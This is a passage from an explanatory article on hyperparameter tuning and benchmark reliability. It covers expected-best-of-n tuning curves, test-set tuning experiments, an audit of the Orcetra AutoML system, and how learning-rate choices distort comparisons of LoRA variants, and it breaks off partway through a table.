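2. The best of n configurations scores at most v only if all n do. The draws are independent, so the chance is that share to the power n.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, v₁ to v_N. If there are no ties, the share at or below vᵢ is i/N. The chance that the best of n equals vᵢ is therefore (i/N)ⁿ − ((i−1)/N)ⁿ.
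4. Multiply each score by its chance and add the results.

expected best of n = Σ vᵢ × [(i/N)ⁿ − ((i−1)/N)ⁿ]

Suppose model A has validation scores of 74, 75, 76 and 77, and model B has 62, 70, 76 and 80. If we draw two of a model's scores at random with replacement (n = 2), the chances that the best score drawn is its lowest, second-lowest, second-highest or highest are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16. B's expected best score is therefore (62 + 3 × 70 + 5 × 76 + 7 × 80) / 16 = 75.8, and A's, calculated the same way, is 76.1.

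This formula can draw the same recorded score twice. A real search of two configurations produces two separate results, so it is also reasonable to average the best score over all pairs of different entries in the list. The next table gives both versions.

| Configurations tried, n | A, with repeats | B, with repeats | A, without repeats | B, without repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.5 | 72.0 | 75.5 | 72.0 |
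| 2 | 76.1 | 75.8 | 76.3 | 77.0 |
| 3 | 76.4 | 77.4 | 76.8 | 79.0 |
| 4 | 76.6 | 78.3 | 77.0 | 80.0 |

Model A is better if a researcher can try only one configuration, and model B is better if they can try three or four. With two, the better model depends on which version of the calculation they use.

### Why a biased estimate can name the right winner more often

*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that drawing configurations with repeats underestimates the expected best score from n configurations whenever n is above 1 and scores vary, because drawing the same configuration again can't raise the best score. The estimate without repeats is unbiased.

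The bias can change which model appears to win. Tang and colleagues simulated searches for two models that classify news articles, an LSTM and a simpler multilayer perceptron (MLP). The LSTM was harder to tune but better after a long search. With 25 recorded scores per model, the version with repeats put the MLP ahead on average for budgets of 20 to 25 configurations, although the LSTM was truly ahead.

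Dodge and colleagues replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) by counting how often each of three estimators gave the wrong winner in synthetic and realistic scenarios. The two biased estimators each did so less often than the unbiased one.

A biased estimator can do better because choosing a winner depends only on the difference between two estimates. If both are too low by a similar amount, most of the bias cancels and the noise remains. When n equals the number of recorded scores, the unbiased estimate is the top score. In a search of 15 to 30 configurations, the biased estimate, which samples scores with replacement, gives the top score about 64% of the weight and the runner-up about 24%, so it is less sensitive to one lucky result.

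Suppose the true lead is 1.0 point. An unbiased estimate of the lead with a standard deviation of 1.5 points picks the wrong winner about 25% of the time. A biased estimate that shrinks the lead to 0.8 points but has a standard deviation of 1.0 is wrong about 21% of the time. If the bias falls mainly on the better model and shrinks the lead to 0.4 points, the error rate rises to 34%. Tang and colleagues' example resembles this last case, because a model that is harder to tune has more widely spread scores, so repeated draws lower its estimated score more.

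### Boo_n and the reward for running more experiments

*A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst, 2018) proposed almost the same calculation for test scores a year before *Show Your Work*. Its measure, Boo_n, is the expected test score of the model with the best validation score out of n. It uses the same weights as the formula above, but applies them to the test scores of models ranked by validation score.

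"A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance" proposes reporting the expected performance of the best of n trained models, because the usual practice of reporting the single best result rewards running more experiments. The paper evaluates 197 random configurations of the AS Reader, a network that fills in missing words in passages from children's books. The expected test accuracy of the model with the best validation score was 61.3% when one configuration was tried, 63.3% with five and 63.5% with twenty. Two teams using the same network could therefore publish scores 2 points apart if one ran five experiments and the other ran one. That difference is larger than the median gap between successive published results on this benchmark, which was 1.15 points.

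This reward depends on how well validation scores predict test scores. If both are normally distributed, with a correlation of ρ, then:

Boo_n = average test score + ρ × (standard deviation of test scores) × (expected maximum of n standard normal draws)

Across random configurations of the AS Reader, the rank correlation between validation and test scores was 0.83. When Bajgar and colleagues retrained a single configuration with different random numbers, it was only 0.10 to 0.18 for the AS Reader and an image classifier. If we treat these as ordinary linear correlations, choosing the best of five by validation score raises the expected test score by about 0.97 standard deviations with varied configurations, but by only 0.12 to 0.21 with retrained copies. Much of the gain from a longer search therefore comes from finding better configurations, which improves test performance but isn't evidence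 of a better design.

A researcher must still choose n. Bajgar and colleagues used 5, because the AS Reader took about two hours to train and someone else could repeat five runs overnight.

### Confidence bands for tuning curves

A tuning curve plots the expected best score against n, the number of configurations tried, and a curve estimated from one search can be badly wrong. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He drew two samples of 25 configurations per model from Tang and colleagues' news-classification records. In one sample, the LSTM overtook the MLP after 13 or 20 configurations, depending on the estimator, but in the other it never did. The curves did not show that the data were insufficient.

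The bootstrap does not solve this, because resampled lists never contain a score above the best one recorded. Tang and colleagues found that 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time once the budget reached 20, even with 50 recorded scores.

Lourie, Cho and He instead calculate limits for the whole curve. They use the median best score, which half of all searches would beat:

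1. For every score y, they find lower and upper limits for F(y), the chance that a random configuration scores at most y. The limits hold for all scores at once with a chosen probability.
2. They raise both limits to the power k, which gives limits for the best of k configurations.
3. They find the scores at which these limits reach one half. These are the upper and lower ends of the band at budget k.

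For k = 10, F(y) must equal 0.5^(1/10), or 0.933, so the median best score from ten configurations is the 93.3rd percentile of single-configuration scores. A researcher needs enough scores to estimate that percentile.

The bands show how much data is needed to claim that two curves cross. Lourie, Cho and He found that an 80% band needs about 6.25 recorded configurations per unit of budget; with fewer, the band has no upper limit. The film-review experiment recorded 50 configurations per model, so its bands have upper limits only up to a budget of 8. Confirming a crossing at a budget of 10 would take at least 63 configurations per model, and more if the curves are close.

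They suggest a tentative rule for comparing two methods. The evidence is weak if one method's band excludes the other's estimated curve, fair if each band excludes the other's curve, and strong if the bands do not overlap. Each condition must hold over a substantial part of the graph. With 48 configurations each, they found strong evidence that DeBERTaV3 beats its predecessor DeBERTa on MultiNLI. They extend this to all budgets, but 48 configurations support an upper limit only for budgets up to about 8. Longer searches require more data or an assumption about the shape of the distribution, such as the noisy quadratic that Lourie and colleagues fitted later.

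Even a narrow band applies only to one search space. Any method tunes quickly if the researcher has already narrowed the ranges to good values, and researchers have often had years to do this for older methods. The bands also require random search.

Recent papers use similar curves without bands. Dragoi, Gogianu and Burceanu (2026), in *Closing the gap on tabular data with Fourier and Implicit Categorical Features*, compared neural networks with XGBoost on 68 tasks, using 150 random configurations of each. They averaged over 15 random orderings of the same 150 runs, which smooths the curve but does not show how much a new set of 150 would change it.

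### Deploying the best model found

A company that trains twenty versions of a translation system will use the best and discard the rest, so the best score, rather than the average, seems the right one to report. Bajgar and colleagues accept this argument and therefore propose an expected maximum instead of a mean.

They reply that a maximum has meaning only for a stated number of attempts. If scores follow a normal distribution, there is no best possible score, because a long enough search will find a higher one. Even where a limit exists, such as 100% accuracy, the best possible model may be too rare for anyone to find. No one can refute a claim that a model once reached a certain score, either, however many researchers fail to match it.

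The reply is convincing when the claim is about a method, because other people will tune the method for themselves. It matters less to someone who downloads the weights, since they get the selected model without repeating the search. For users who can do only one training run, the mean or median result is more useful than the maximum.

Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference and found that only 10% reported how many configurations the researchers had tried. They suggest a rule for comparing methods whose tuning budgets are known but unequal. If the method with the smaller budget wins, tuning it more would not change the conclusion. If the method with the larger budget wins, the reason could be the method, the budget or both.

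Methods given the same number of configurations may still use different amounts of computing time. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) describes comparisons of automated machine-learning systems in which nobody enforced the time limits. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compares two optimizers, Muon and AdamW, using 23 configurations of each per task. On two small language models, Muon's average loss over training was 3% to 4% lower when both optimizers processed the same amount of data, but AdamW was ahead by 3% to 7% when both had the same training time.

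Muon also needed more tuning. With one configuration picked at random from the 23, Muon's expected loss was 13.7% worse than its best of the 23, and AdamW's was 7.5% worse than its own best. With five configurations, the gaps were 1.7% and 0.4%. These are averages over four tasks in shorter training runs. If they also held for the full language-model runs, AdamW would be slightly ahead with one configuration and Muon would be ahead with five.

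### What a runner-up swap adds to a tuning curve

A tuning curve estimates what other searches of various lengths would find. A runner-up swap instead uses the search that was actually run and tests whether its result depends on one configuration. The two methods can give different impressions of the same data.

In the invented example, B beats A by 80 to 77 after four configurations. Each model's second-best configuration scores 76, so using those scores instead removes the lead. If B's second-best had scored 79, B would still lead by 3 points after the swap. But B's expected best of four, calculated by sampling configurations with replacement, would rise only from 78.3 to 79.1. The expected-best curve therefore barely differs between a win that depends on one configuration and a win that two configurations support.

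The gap between first and second place has little effect on the end of the curve. As with the expected maximum of normal scores, the last step of the curve without repeats equals that gap divided by N. With 50 configurations, a one-point lead over the runner-up produces a last step of only 0.02 points. The curve therefore looks flat, and a reader could wrongly conclude that many configurations do about as well as the best.

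Most tuning curves also plot validation scores, which are inflated because the same scores were used to select the best configuration. Replacing the best tuned model with the runner-up and scoring it on test data avoids this problem, but doesn't show how the result would change if fewer or more configurations were tried.

Dodge and colleagues' film-review results show that a published curve alone may not determine which model leads once each best model is replaced by its runner-up. The best CNN led the best logistic regression by 0.7 points on validation data. The CNN's expected best score from 16 configurations was 39.5%, so its runner-up must have scored at least 39.1%. The runner-up for logistic regression scored between 39.5% and 39.8%. After the replacement, the CNN could be anywhere from 0.7 points behind to 1.0 point ahead. The two runner-up validation scores would give the exact gap,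 and their test scores would allow the same comparison on test data.

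## Tuning on the test set: eight architectures and one AutoML system

A test score is a fair estimate only if researchers did not use the test set to choose the configuration. They often break this rule, partly because many benchmarks keep their official test labels secret, so papers report scores on the validation set instead. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, found examples in widely used code. For instance, the published recipe for the language model RoBERTa keeps the version of the network that scores best on the development set of GLUE, a collection of language tasks, and reports that same score.

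How much tuning on the test set distorts a comparison depends on which methods are tuned that way. Suppose it raises method A's score by a points and method B's by b points. If only A is tuned on the test set, A's lead over B grows by a points. If both are, the lead changes by a − b, which is close to zero when the gains are similar. Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect when every method is tuned on the test set, and an audit of Orcetra, an automated machine-learning tool, measured it when only one is.

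### Thirty searches for each architecture

Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models. They used five benchmarks, eight network architectures on each, 30 repetitions per architecture and 30 configurations per repetition. MNIST-1D asks a network to recognize digits drawn as one-dimensional signals, and CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes. The other three are GLUE tasks: RTE (does one text follow from another?), MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) and CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?). Each repetition had five steps:

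1. Draw a training set at random from the pool of examples, with replacement, until it is as large as the pool. This leaves out about 37% of the examples.
2. Divide the left-out examples into a validation set and a test set of equal size.
3. Draw 30 random configurations. The random seed for the initial weights counts as one of the hyperparameters.
4. Train one model under each configuration and score it on both sets.
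5. Pick the model with the best validation score and, separately, the model with the best test score. Compare their test scores.

The design is paired because both picks come from the same 30 trained models and the same data, so any difference between the two test scores comes from the choice alone. This difference equals the test regret that Schneider and colleagues calculated from tuning records. It can never be negative, so the size of the rise in average score is more informative than the fact that the average rose for all 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark.

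| Benchmark | Test examples | Average gain from choosing on the test set, in points | Run-to-run standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 0.72 to 1.56 | 1.76 to 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.21 to 0.29 |
| RTE | 509 | 1.26 to 2.81 | 1.75 to 2.73 |
| MRPC | 750 | 0.99 to 1.58 | 1.21 to 1.41 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 0.76 to 0.97 |

The ranges cover the eight architectures. In 35 of the 40 combinations, the gain was smaller than the standard deviation of the architecture's validation-tuned score across the 30 repetitions. Four of the five exceptions were on MRPC. The fifth was DistilBERT on RTE, which gained 2.81 points against a standard deviation of 2.25.

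The gain from tuning on the test set was exactly zero in 48% of the CIFAR-10 searches and 41% of the MNIST-1D searches, nearly always because the same configuration came first on the validation and test sets. The gains on CIFAR-10 were luck with particular test images, and they disappeared when Fregonara and colleagues rescored the chosen models on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected set of 2,000 similar photographs. The models chosen on validation data averaged 86.16% there, and those chosen on test data averaged 86.12%.

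On CIFAR-10, replacing the validation winner with the runner-up could raise the average test score by at most 0.08 to 0.18 points, depending on the architecture, because a swap can't gain more than the test regret. These limits don't show how much a swap could lower the score. Fregonara and colleagues recorded validation and test scores for all 30 configurations, so they could calculate the effect of a swap without new training, but their paper doesn't report results for runners-up.

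### One test-tuned competitor or eight

Selecting one architecture's configuration on the test set, while selecting those of its seven rivals on validation data, moved that architecture up the ranking in 18 of the 40 cases. On RTE, for example, BERT-base's average accuracy rose from 67.85% to 69.60%, which moved it from fifth place to third, past ALBERT (68.35%) and XLNet (68.53%). When all eight configurations were selected on the test set, ALBERT rose to 70.03% and XLNet to 70.45%, and BERT-base was fifth again.

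| Benchmark | Overtook a rival when only it was test-tuned | Overtook a rival when all eight were |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| RTE | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| MRPC | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| CoLA | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

Tuning all eight architectures on the test set changed the ranking on only two of the five benchmarks, and on each of those one pair swapped places. On MRPC, MobileBERT gained 1.25 points and ELECTRA-small gained 1.58, which turned MobileBERT's lead of 0.30 points into a deficit of 0.03. On CoLA, DistilBERT passed XLNet, which had led it by 0.14 points. The top architecture stayed the same on all five benchmarks. Kendall's tau between the rankings with and without test-set tuning was 0.93 on MRPC and CoLA and 1 on the other three. Fregonara's master's thesis (2026), an earlier version of the study with the same title, covered only MNIST-1D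 and CIFAR-10 and found no changes in rank.

The ranking was fairly easy to preserve because many architectures were far apart. On RTE, 14.6 points separated first place from last, while the gains differed by at most 1.6 points. New methods often beat their closest rival by much less; in DomainBed, for example, CORAL beat ERM by 0.2 points. On CIFAR-10, the architectures were so far apart relative to the gains that even one-sided test-tuning moved only one of them. Fregonara and colleagues therefore give that benchmark little weight in their conclusion.

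The searches also exploited the test set only mildly, because random search can't adapt to test scores as Bayesian optimization or a researcher adjusting settings by hand could. Fregonara and colleagues tried a longer search, with 100 configurations and 10,000 test examples, for one MNIST-1D network, and the gain remained small relative to the noise. They did not test regression or the larger GLUE tasks, and the language datasets they used have only 2,767 to 9,594 examples in total.

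### How unstable a single ranking is

The rankings above are averages over 30 repetitions, but many published comparisons use one search per method. Fregonara and colleagues therefore also ranked the eight architectures (28 pairs) within each repetition, using the test scores of the models chosen on validation data, and compared these rankings across repetitions.

| Benchmark | Pairs in a different order in another repetition | Pairs that change order when all eight switch to test-tuning in the same repetition |
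|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 5.07 | 2.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.48 | 1.00 |
| RTE | 5.18 | 2.50 |
| MRPC | 7.21 | 3.60 |
| CoLA | 3.98 | 2.00 |

Repeating the experiment with new data splits and configurations changed the order of about 2.0 to 2.5 times as many pairs as switching every architecture to tuning on the test set. On MRPC, about a quarter of the pairs changed order between two repetitions (Kendall's tau of about 0.49).

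If each score has independent normal noise, the published averages and standard deviations for MRPC imply that about 6.9 of the 28 pairs should change order between two repetitions, close to the observed 7.21. By the same calculation, a single repetition puts about five pairs in the wrong order.

Rankings are probably steadier on an ordinary benchmark, where all methods use one test set and the noise they share cancels when their scores are compared. According to the paper's description of its random seeds, each architecture had its own data split in each repetition, so the eight scores lacked this shared noise.

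### The probability of outperforming

The design of the experiment follows Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, who proposed judging a method by how often it wins. The probability of outperforming, P(A > B), is the chance that A scores higher than B when a researcher repeats the whole experiment with new data splits, new random seeds and, if affordable, new hyperparameter searches. Their test works like this:

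1. Run both methods N times. In each repetition, give A and B the same data split and, where possible, the same seeds.
2. Calculate the share of repetitions in which A scores higher. This estimates P(A > B).
3. Draw N repetitions at random with replacement, recalculate the share, and do this many times to get a 95% interval.
4. Conclude that A is better if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75.

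If A wins 24 of 30 repetitions, the estimate is 0.80 and the interval runs from about 0.63 to 0.93, so A passes. With 18 wins, the interval runs from about 0.43 to 0.77, so the result could be noise.

The first condition excludes results that chance could explain, and the second excludes differences too small to matter. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend 0.75 because it separated ordinary fluctuations from typical published improvements on the five tasks they studied. For two methods with equal, independent normal noise, it corresponds to a true lead of 0.95 standard deviations. The required number of repetitions comes from a formula by the statistician Gottfried Noether:

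N ≥ [(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)) / (√6 × (0.5 − γ))]²

Here γ is the threshold, α is the accepted rate of false positives, β is the accepted rate of missed improvements, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. With γ = 0.75 and both error rates at 5%, N is 29, and Fregonara and colleagues used 30. Detecting smaller differences takes far more repetitions, with 181 needed for a threshold of 0.6 and 722 for 0.55.

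In simulations based on their five tasks, Bouthillier and colleagues compared this test with two common practices. Comparing one run of each method gave a false positive about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of real improvements. Averaging 50 runs and requiring a lead as large as a typical published improvement gave few false positives but missed about 90% of real improvements. The probability-of-outperforming test gave a false positive about 5% of the time and missed about 30%.

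Comparing the top two architectures on each of Fregonara and colleagues' benchmarks with this measure shows that some first places mean little. The probabilities below are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, assuming independent normal noise.

| Benchmark | First and second place, both validation-tuned | Lead in points | P(first beats second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | MLP-Giant, MLP-Huge | 0.34 | 0.54 |
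| CIFAR-10 | Shake-Shake, ResNet-9 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| RTE | RoBERTa, DeBERTaV3 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| MRPC | DeBERTaV3, RoBERTa | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| CoLA | DeBERTaV3, RoBERTa | 1.25 | 0.85 |

Only the winners on CIFAR-10 and CoLA exceed 0.75. On the other three benchmarks, a researcher who ran the experiment once would find the runner-up ahead more than 40% of the time. The same architecture still won on these benchmarks when hyperparameters were tuned on the test set, but only on average over 30 repetitions.

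Fregonara and colleagues also used the measure to compare test-tuning with validation-tuning, counting ties as half a win. The comparison adds little, because a test-tuned model can't score lower on the test set than the validation-tuned model from the same search. The measure therefore can't fall below 0.5, and a higher value means only that the two choices sometimes differed.

Bouthillier and colleagues also measured how much the hyperparameter search contributes to variation in final scores. They repeated each search 20 times, with up to 200 configurations and the other sources of randomness held fixed. On average, the scores varied about as much as when only the initial weights changed. Changing the data split caused more variation than either.

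Repeating the whole search 100 times took 1,070 hours of computing, compared with 21 hours for tuning once and then retraining the chosen configuration with new splits and seeds. The faster procedure gave much better estimates than varying only the initial weights. But it always uses the winning configuration, so it cannot show whether the method would still win with the runner-up configuration.

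### Reused test sets in ImageNet and Kaggle

Two studies from 2019 had already found that model rankings remain reliable even after heavy reuse of a test set. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as possible. Researchers had been tuning models on the original test images for almost ten years. Fregonara and colleagues later used the 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images.

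Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images, but the order of the models hardly changed. Each additional point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 points for CIFAR-10, so more accurate models tended to lose less. If reusing the old test set had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had the most opportunity to adapt to it.

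Recht and colleagues attribute most of the drop to slightly harder images. When they used three rules to sample correctly labelled ImageNet pictures, average accuracy varied by 14 points. They could not rule out that reusing the test set had inflated all the scores by a similar amount, which would leave the models' ranking unchanged, as in Fregonara and colleagues' experiment.

The ranking was less stable at the top. PNASNet was the best ImageNet model on the old images, with 82.9%, but came third on the new ones. NASNet moved from fourth, with 82.5%, to first. Both scored 72.2% on the new images. A stable ranking overall is therefore weak evidence that a narrow win would hold on new images.

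*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions. During a competition, contestants see their score on a public part of the test set and can submit again. A private part, which gives no feedback until the end, decides the winner. The difference between the two scores shows how far contestants adapted to the public part. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* notes that this difference is closely related to meta-overfitting.

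In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, public and private scores were nearly equal overall. Among the top tenth of submissions, the differences were somewhat clearer but usually below one point. The exceptions had unusual test data, such as a public set of only 90 examples or brain recordings from seven people. Kaggle contestants can respond to every public score, so these results partly address adaptive tuning, which Fregonara and colleagues' random searches did not test.

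Many researchers had expected worse, and *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper in favour of competitions, calls both results surprising. But a difference of less than a point can decide who wins. Bouthillier and colleagues note that with hundreds of contestants, the choice of winner is partly arbitrary, because another test set might have ranked them slightly differently.

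### The audit of Orcetra

In the ImageNet and Kaggle studies, all competitors had access to the same test scores, but in the evaluation of Orcetra only one did. Orcetra is an AutoML system, software that automatically chooses a learning algorithm and its hyperparameters. Its developers, Guilin Zhang and Kai Zhao, compared it with two established systems, AutoGluon and FLAML, on 513 tabular datasets. With a nominal limit of 60 seconds per dataset, Orcetra had the best score on 57.1% of them, AutoGluon on 21.6% and FLAML on 10.9%, with ties on the rest.

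When they audited this result in *Winning by Peeking*, they found two main faults:

- Orcetra scored every candidate model on the test set and reported the best score. AutoGluon and FLAML chose their models using training data and used the test set once.
- Orcetra checked the clock only before starting a new model, and never interrupted one that was running. It used a median of 120 seconds per dataset, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon.

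Zhang and Zhao then reran 143 of the datasets. This time Orcetra chose its model on validation data, an external timer stopped the search, and each system had an equal share of the computer's processors. Orcetra's win rate fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. In direct comparisons, it still beat FLAML by 73 to 62 and AutoGluon by 68 to 62, but chance could easily explain both margins.

To find out how much the choice on test data had contributed, they scored the same Orcetra searches in three ways on 104 datasets:

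| How Orcetra's model was chosen and scored | Orcetra wins | AutoGluon wins | FLAML wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best test score | 37.5% | 26.0% | 27.9% | 8.7% |
| Best validation score, same training data | 32.7% | 27.9% | 31.7% | 7.7% |
| Best validation score, then retrained on all the training data | 40.4% | 21.2% | 29.8% | 8.7% |

The first two rows differ only in how the model was chosen, so choosing on test data added 4.8 percentage points. Zhang and Zhao attribute most of the rest of the 25-point fall to unequal computing time. The correction helped FLAML most, raising its win rate from 11.2% to 28.0%.

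The fall is well supported, but how much each cause contributed is less certain. A difference of 4.8 points on 104 datasets is only five datasets. It also probably understates the original advantage, because the first row leaves out most of the simple baseline models that Orcetra originally scored on the test set. Zhang and Zhao inferred the share due to computing time from what was left over, without changing the time limit separately.

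An earlier comparison makes that inference harder to accept. With a 30-second limit and one dataset running at a time, Orcetra and FLAML used almost the same median time, 30.0 and 31.3 seconds. Orcetra still beat FLAML on 78.4% of datasets, compared with 51% in the corrected run. Unequal time can't explain most of that difference unless the datasets on which Orcetra ran over the limit had a disproportionate effect. The corrected run was still in progress when the paper came out in August 2026, so its percentages may change.

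Unequal computing conditions clearly produced one misleading result. After adding a new feature, Zhang and Zhao reran the 131 regression datasets, and Orcetra's wins rose from 70 to 91. But the feature never produced the winning model, and Orcetra's score was unchanged on 117 of the datasets. The computer was busier during the second run, so AutoGluon and FLAML, which limit their running time, could try fewer models and often scored worse.

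### Why the selection bias was a fifth of the bound

Zhang and Zhao had expected the choice on test data to matter more. The usual theory of the best of K noisy scores gives a simple upper bound on the inflation:

inflation ≤ σ × √(2 ln K), where σ = √(p(1 − p) / m)

Here p is the accuracy and m is the number of test examples. A typical classification dataset had 6,000 test examples and an accuracy of about 75%, so σ was 0.56 points. With K = 40 candidate models, √(2 ln K) is 2.72. When applied to each dataset separately, the formula predicted an inflation of 1.30 points. The measured bias averaged only 0.27 points. This bias is the test score of the model chosen on test data minus the test score of the model chosen on validation data.

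Part of the explanation is that all the candidates are scored on the same test examples, so their shared noise cancels in comparisons between them, as it does when configurations share validation examples. Only examples that one model gets right and another gets wrong contribute to the difference between their scores.

Suppose two equally good models are both right or both wrong on 95% of 6,000 examples. They differ on the other 300, and each model is equally likely to be the one that is right. The difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of √300 / 6,000, or 0.29 points. If their errors were independent, they would differ on about 2,250 examples, and the standard deviation would be 0.79 points.

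*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) measured this agreement for 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%. Agreement was also high among the models from a random hyperparameter search with 320 configurations on CIFAR-10. The paper proved that such similarity lets researchers test more models on the same data before any score becomes badly misleading.

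For models with about 76% accuracy, 85% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between their errors. The noise that can affect a choice between them is √(1 − 0.6), or 63%, of the noise in a single score. This would reduce the bound from 1.30 to about 0.8 points, so shared test examples cannot explain the whole difference unless Orcetra's candidates were far more alike than the ImageNet models. Zhang and Zhao did not measure the correlation.

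A rough calculation suggests how the other causes contribute:

1. The formula overstates the expected maximum. For 40 independent normal scores it is 2.16 standard deviations, not 2.72. The corrected searches also tried a median of only 16 candidates, for which it is 1.77. This reduces 1.30 points to about 0.85.
2. A correlation of 0.6 between the candidates' errors reduces 0.85 to about 0.53.
3. The rest of the gap probably reflects real differences in quality. The formula assumes equally good candidates, but when one is clearly better than the others, it tends to win on both validation and test data, and choosing on test data gains nothing.

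The results for individual datasets fit the third point. On two-thirds of the classification datasets, both rules led to the same test score. On the remaining third, choosing on test data raised the score by about 0.8 points on average and 3.25 points at most. In the original comparison, Orcetra's median lead over its better rival on classification datasets was only 0.10 points, so an average bias of 0.27 points was enough to turn some losses into wins.

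## Leads that depend on the learning rate: LoRA variants and optimizers

A published lead can also come from training every method at the same learning rate when the methods need different ones. The best recent evidence comes from LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular way to fine-tune a large language model without changing all of its weights. Researchers have proposed dozens of variants, but two studies from 2026 found that most of the improvements shrink or disappear when each variant has its own learning rate, much as the LSTM caught up with newer designs after retuning.

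### How LoRA and its variants work

Each layer of a language model multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights, W, with m rows and n columns. Full fine-tuning adjusts every entry of W. LoRA leaves W fixed and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B, whose product adds a correction:

h = Wx + (α/r) BAx

Here h is the layer's output, A has r rows and n columns, and B has m rows and r columns. The number r is the rank, and α scales the correction. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and r is 8, then A and B together have 65,536 entries, compared with 16.8 million in W. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as it did before fine-tuning. After training, the user can add the correction to W, and the model then runs no slower than the original.

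Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, compared plain LoRA with nine variants. Five of them change the starting values of A and B:

- PiSSA uses the largest components of W.
- MiLoRA uses the smallest components of W.
- OLoRA uses a different factorization of W.
- Init[AB] fills both matrices with random numbers.
- LoRA-GA uses the gradient of the loss on a sample of the new task.

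Three others change the form of the correction. DoRA trains the size and direction of the weights separately, GraLoRA divides W into blocks and gives each its own small matrices, and RandLoRA trains only scaling factors for fixed random matrices. LoFT instead changes how the optimizer updates A and B.

DoRA reported a 37.2% improvement over LoRA on commonsense reasoning, and LoFT reported a further 40.0% over DoRA. But Lee and colleagues found that 46 of 64 papers on LoRA variants used a fixed learning rate, and only one varied the learning rate, batch size and rank. Their count is strict, since a paper that tried only two learning rates for plain LoRA, or tuned only on other types of model, counts as not having tuned it.

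### Peak scores after tuning

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters on mathematics, code, commonsense reasoning and instruction following. They tried four learning rates per factor of ten, and in some cases several batch sizes and ranks. The table shows how far apart the methods were, each at its best learning rate.

| Model and task | Methods compared | Gap between best and worst, in points |
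|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics | 10 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-3-1B, mathematics | 5 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 5 | 0.43 |
| Llama-2-7B, code | 5 | 1.75 |
| Llama-2-13B, mathematics | 5 | 1.81 |

They summarize the differences as 1 to 2 points, but some are slightly larger. With Llama-2-7B on code, LoRA beat DoRA by 2.3 points at rank 8 and PiSSA by 2.65 points at rank 32. These are single runs, and one of the two code tests has only about 160 problems, so chance could account for much of the difference. There is also less evidence for some variants than for others, because only two of the smaller experiments included all ten methods and the instruction-following experiment compared only LoRA and DoRA.

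On Qwen3-0.6B, GraLoRA came first, 0.02 points ahead of LoRA-GA and 0.84 ahead of OLoRA, which came last. Each score is an average of three runs. Judging by the five methods with published standard deviations, seed noise in the difference between two such averages is about 0.21 points, ten times GraLoRA's lead over LoRA-GA. Seed noise alone would separate the first and last of ten equally good methods by only about 0.46 points on average, so some of the 0.84-point gap is probably real.

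A fixed learning rate would have given a very different impression. These are the average accuracies of LoRA and PiSSA on Qwen3-0.6B at rank 128:

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA | PiSSA's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000011 | 43.07% | 48.77% | +5.70 |
| 0.00002 | 48.37% | 49.43% | +1.06 |
| 0.000063 | 49.27% | 48.44% | −0.83 |
| 0.0002 | 49.60% | 43.84% | −5.76 |
| 0.00063 | 47.08% | 34.37% | −12.71 |

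PiSSA scores highest at a learning rate of 0.00002 and LoRA at 0.0002, and their best scores differ by only 0.17 points. Depending on the learning rate, a researcher could report that PiSSA is nearly 6 points better than LoRA or nearly 13 points worse.

### Replacing each method's best configuration

Two methods can nearly tie, as GraLoRA and LoRA-GA do, and so can two configurations of one method. Init[AB], for example, scored 49.29% at a learning rate of 0.00011 and 49.27% at 0.00002. Replacing the winner's best configuration with its second best tends to reverse a result when the two methods' scores are closer together than the scores of those two configurations.

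Lee and colleagues published accuracy at every learning rate they tested for LoRA and four variants, in nine combinations of model, task and rank. They did not replace the best tuned model with the runner-up, so the leads below are calculated from their scores, with all batch sizes pooled for each method.

| Model, task and rank | First and second method | Published lead | First method uses its runner-up | Both use their runners-up |
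|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics, 8 | MiLoRA, DoRA | +0.33 | +0.30 | +0.50 |
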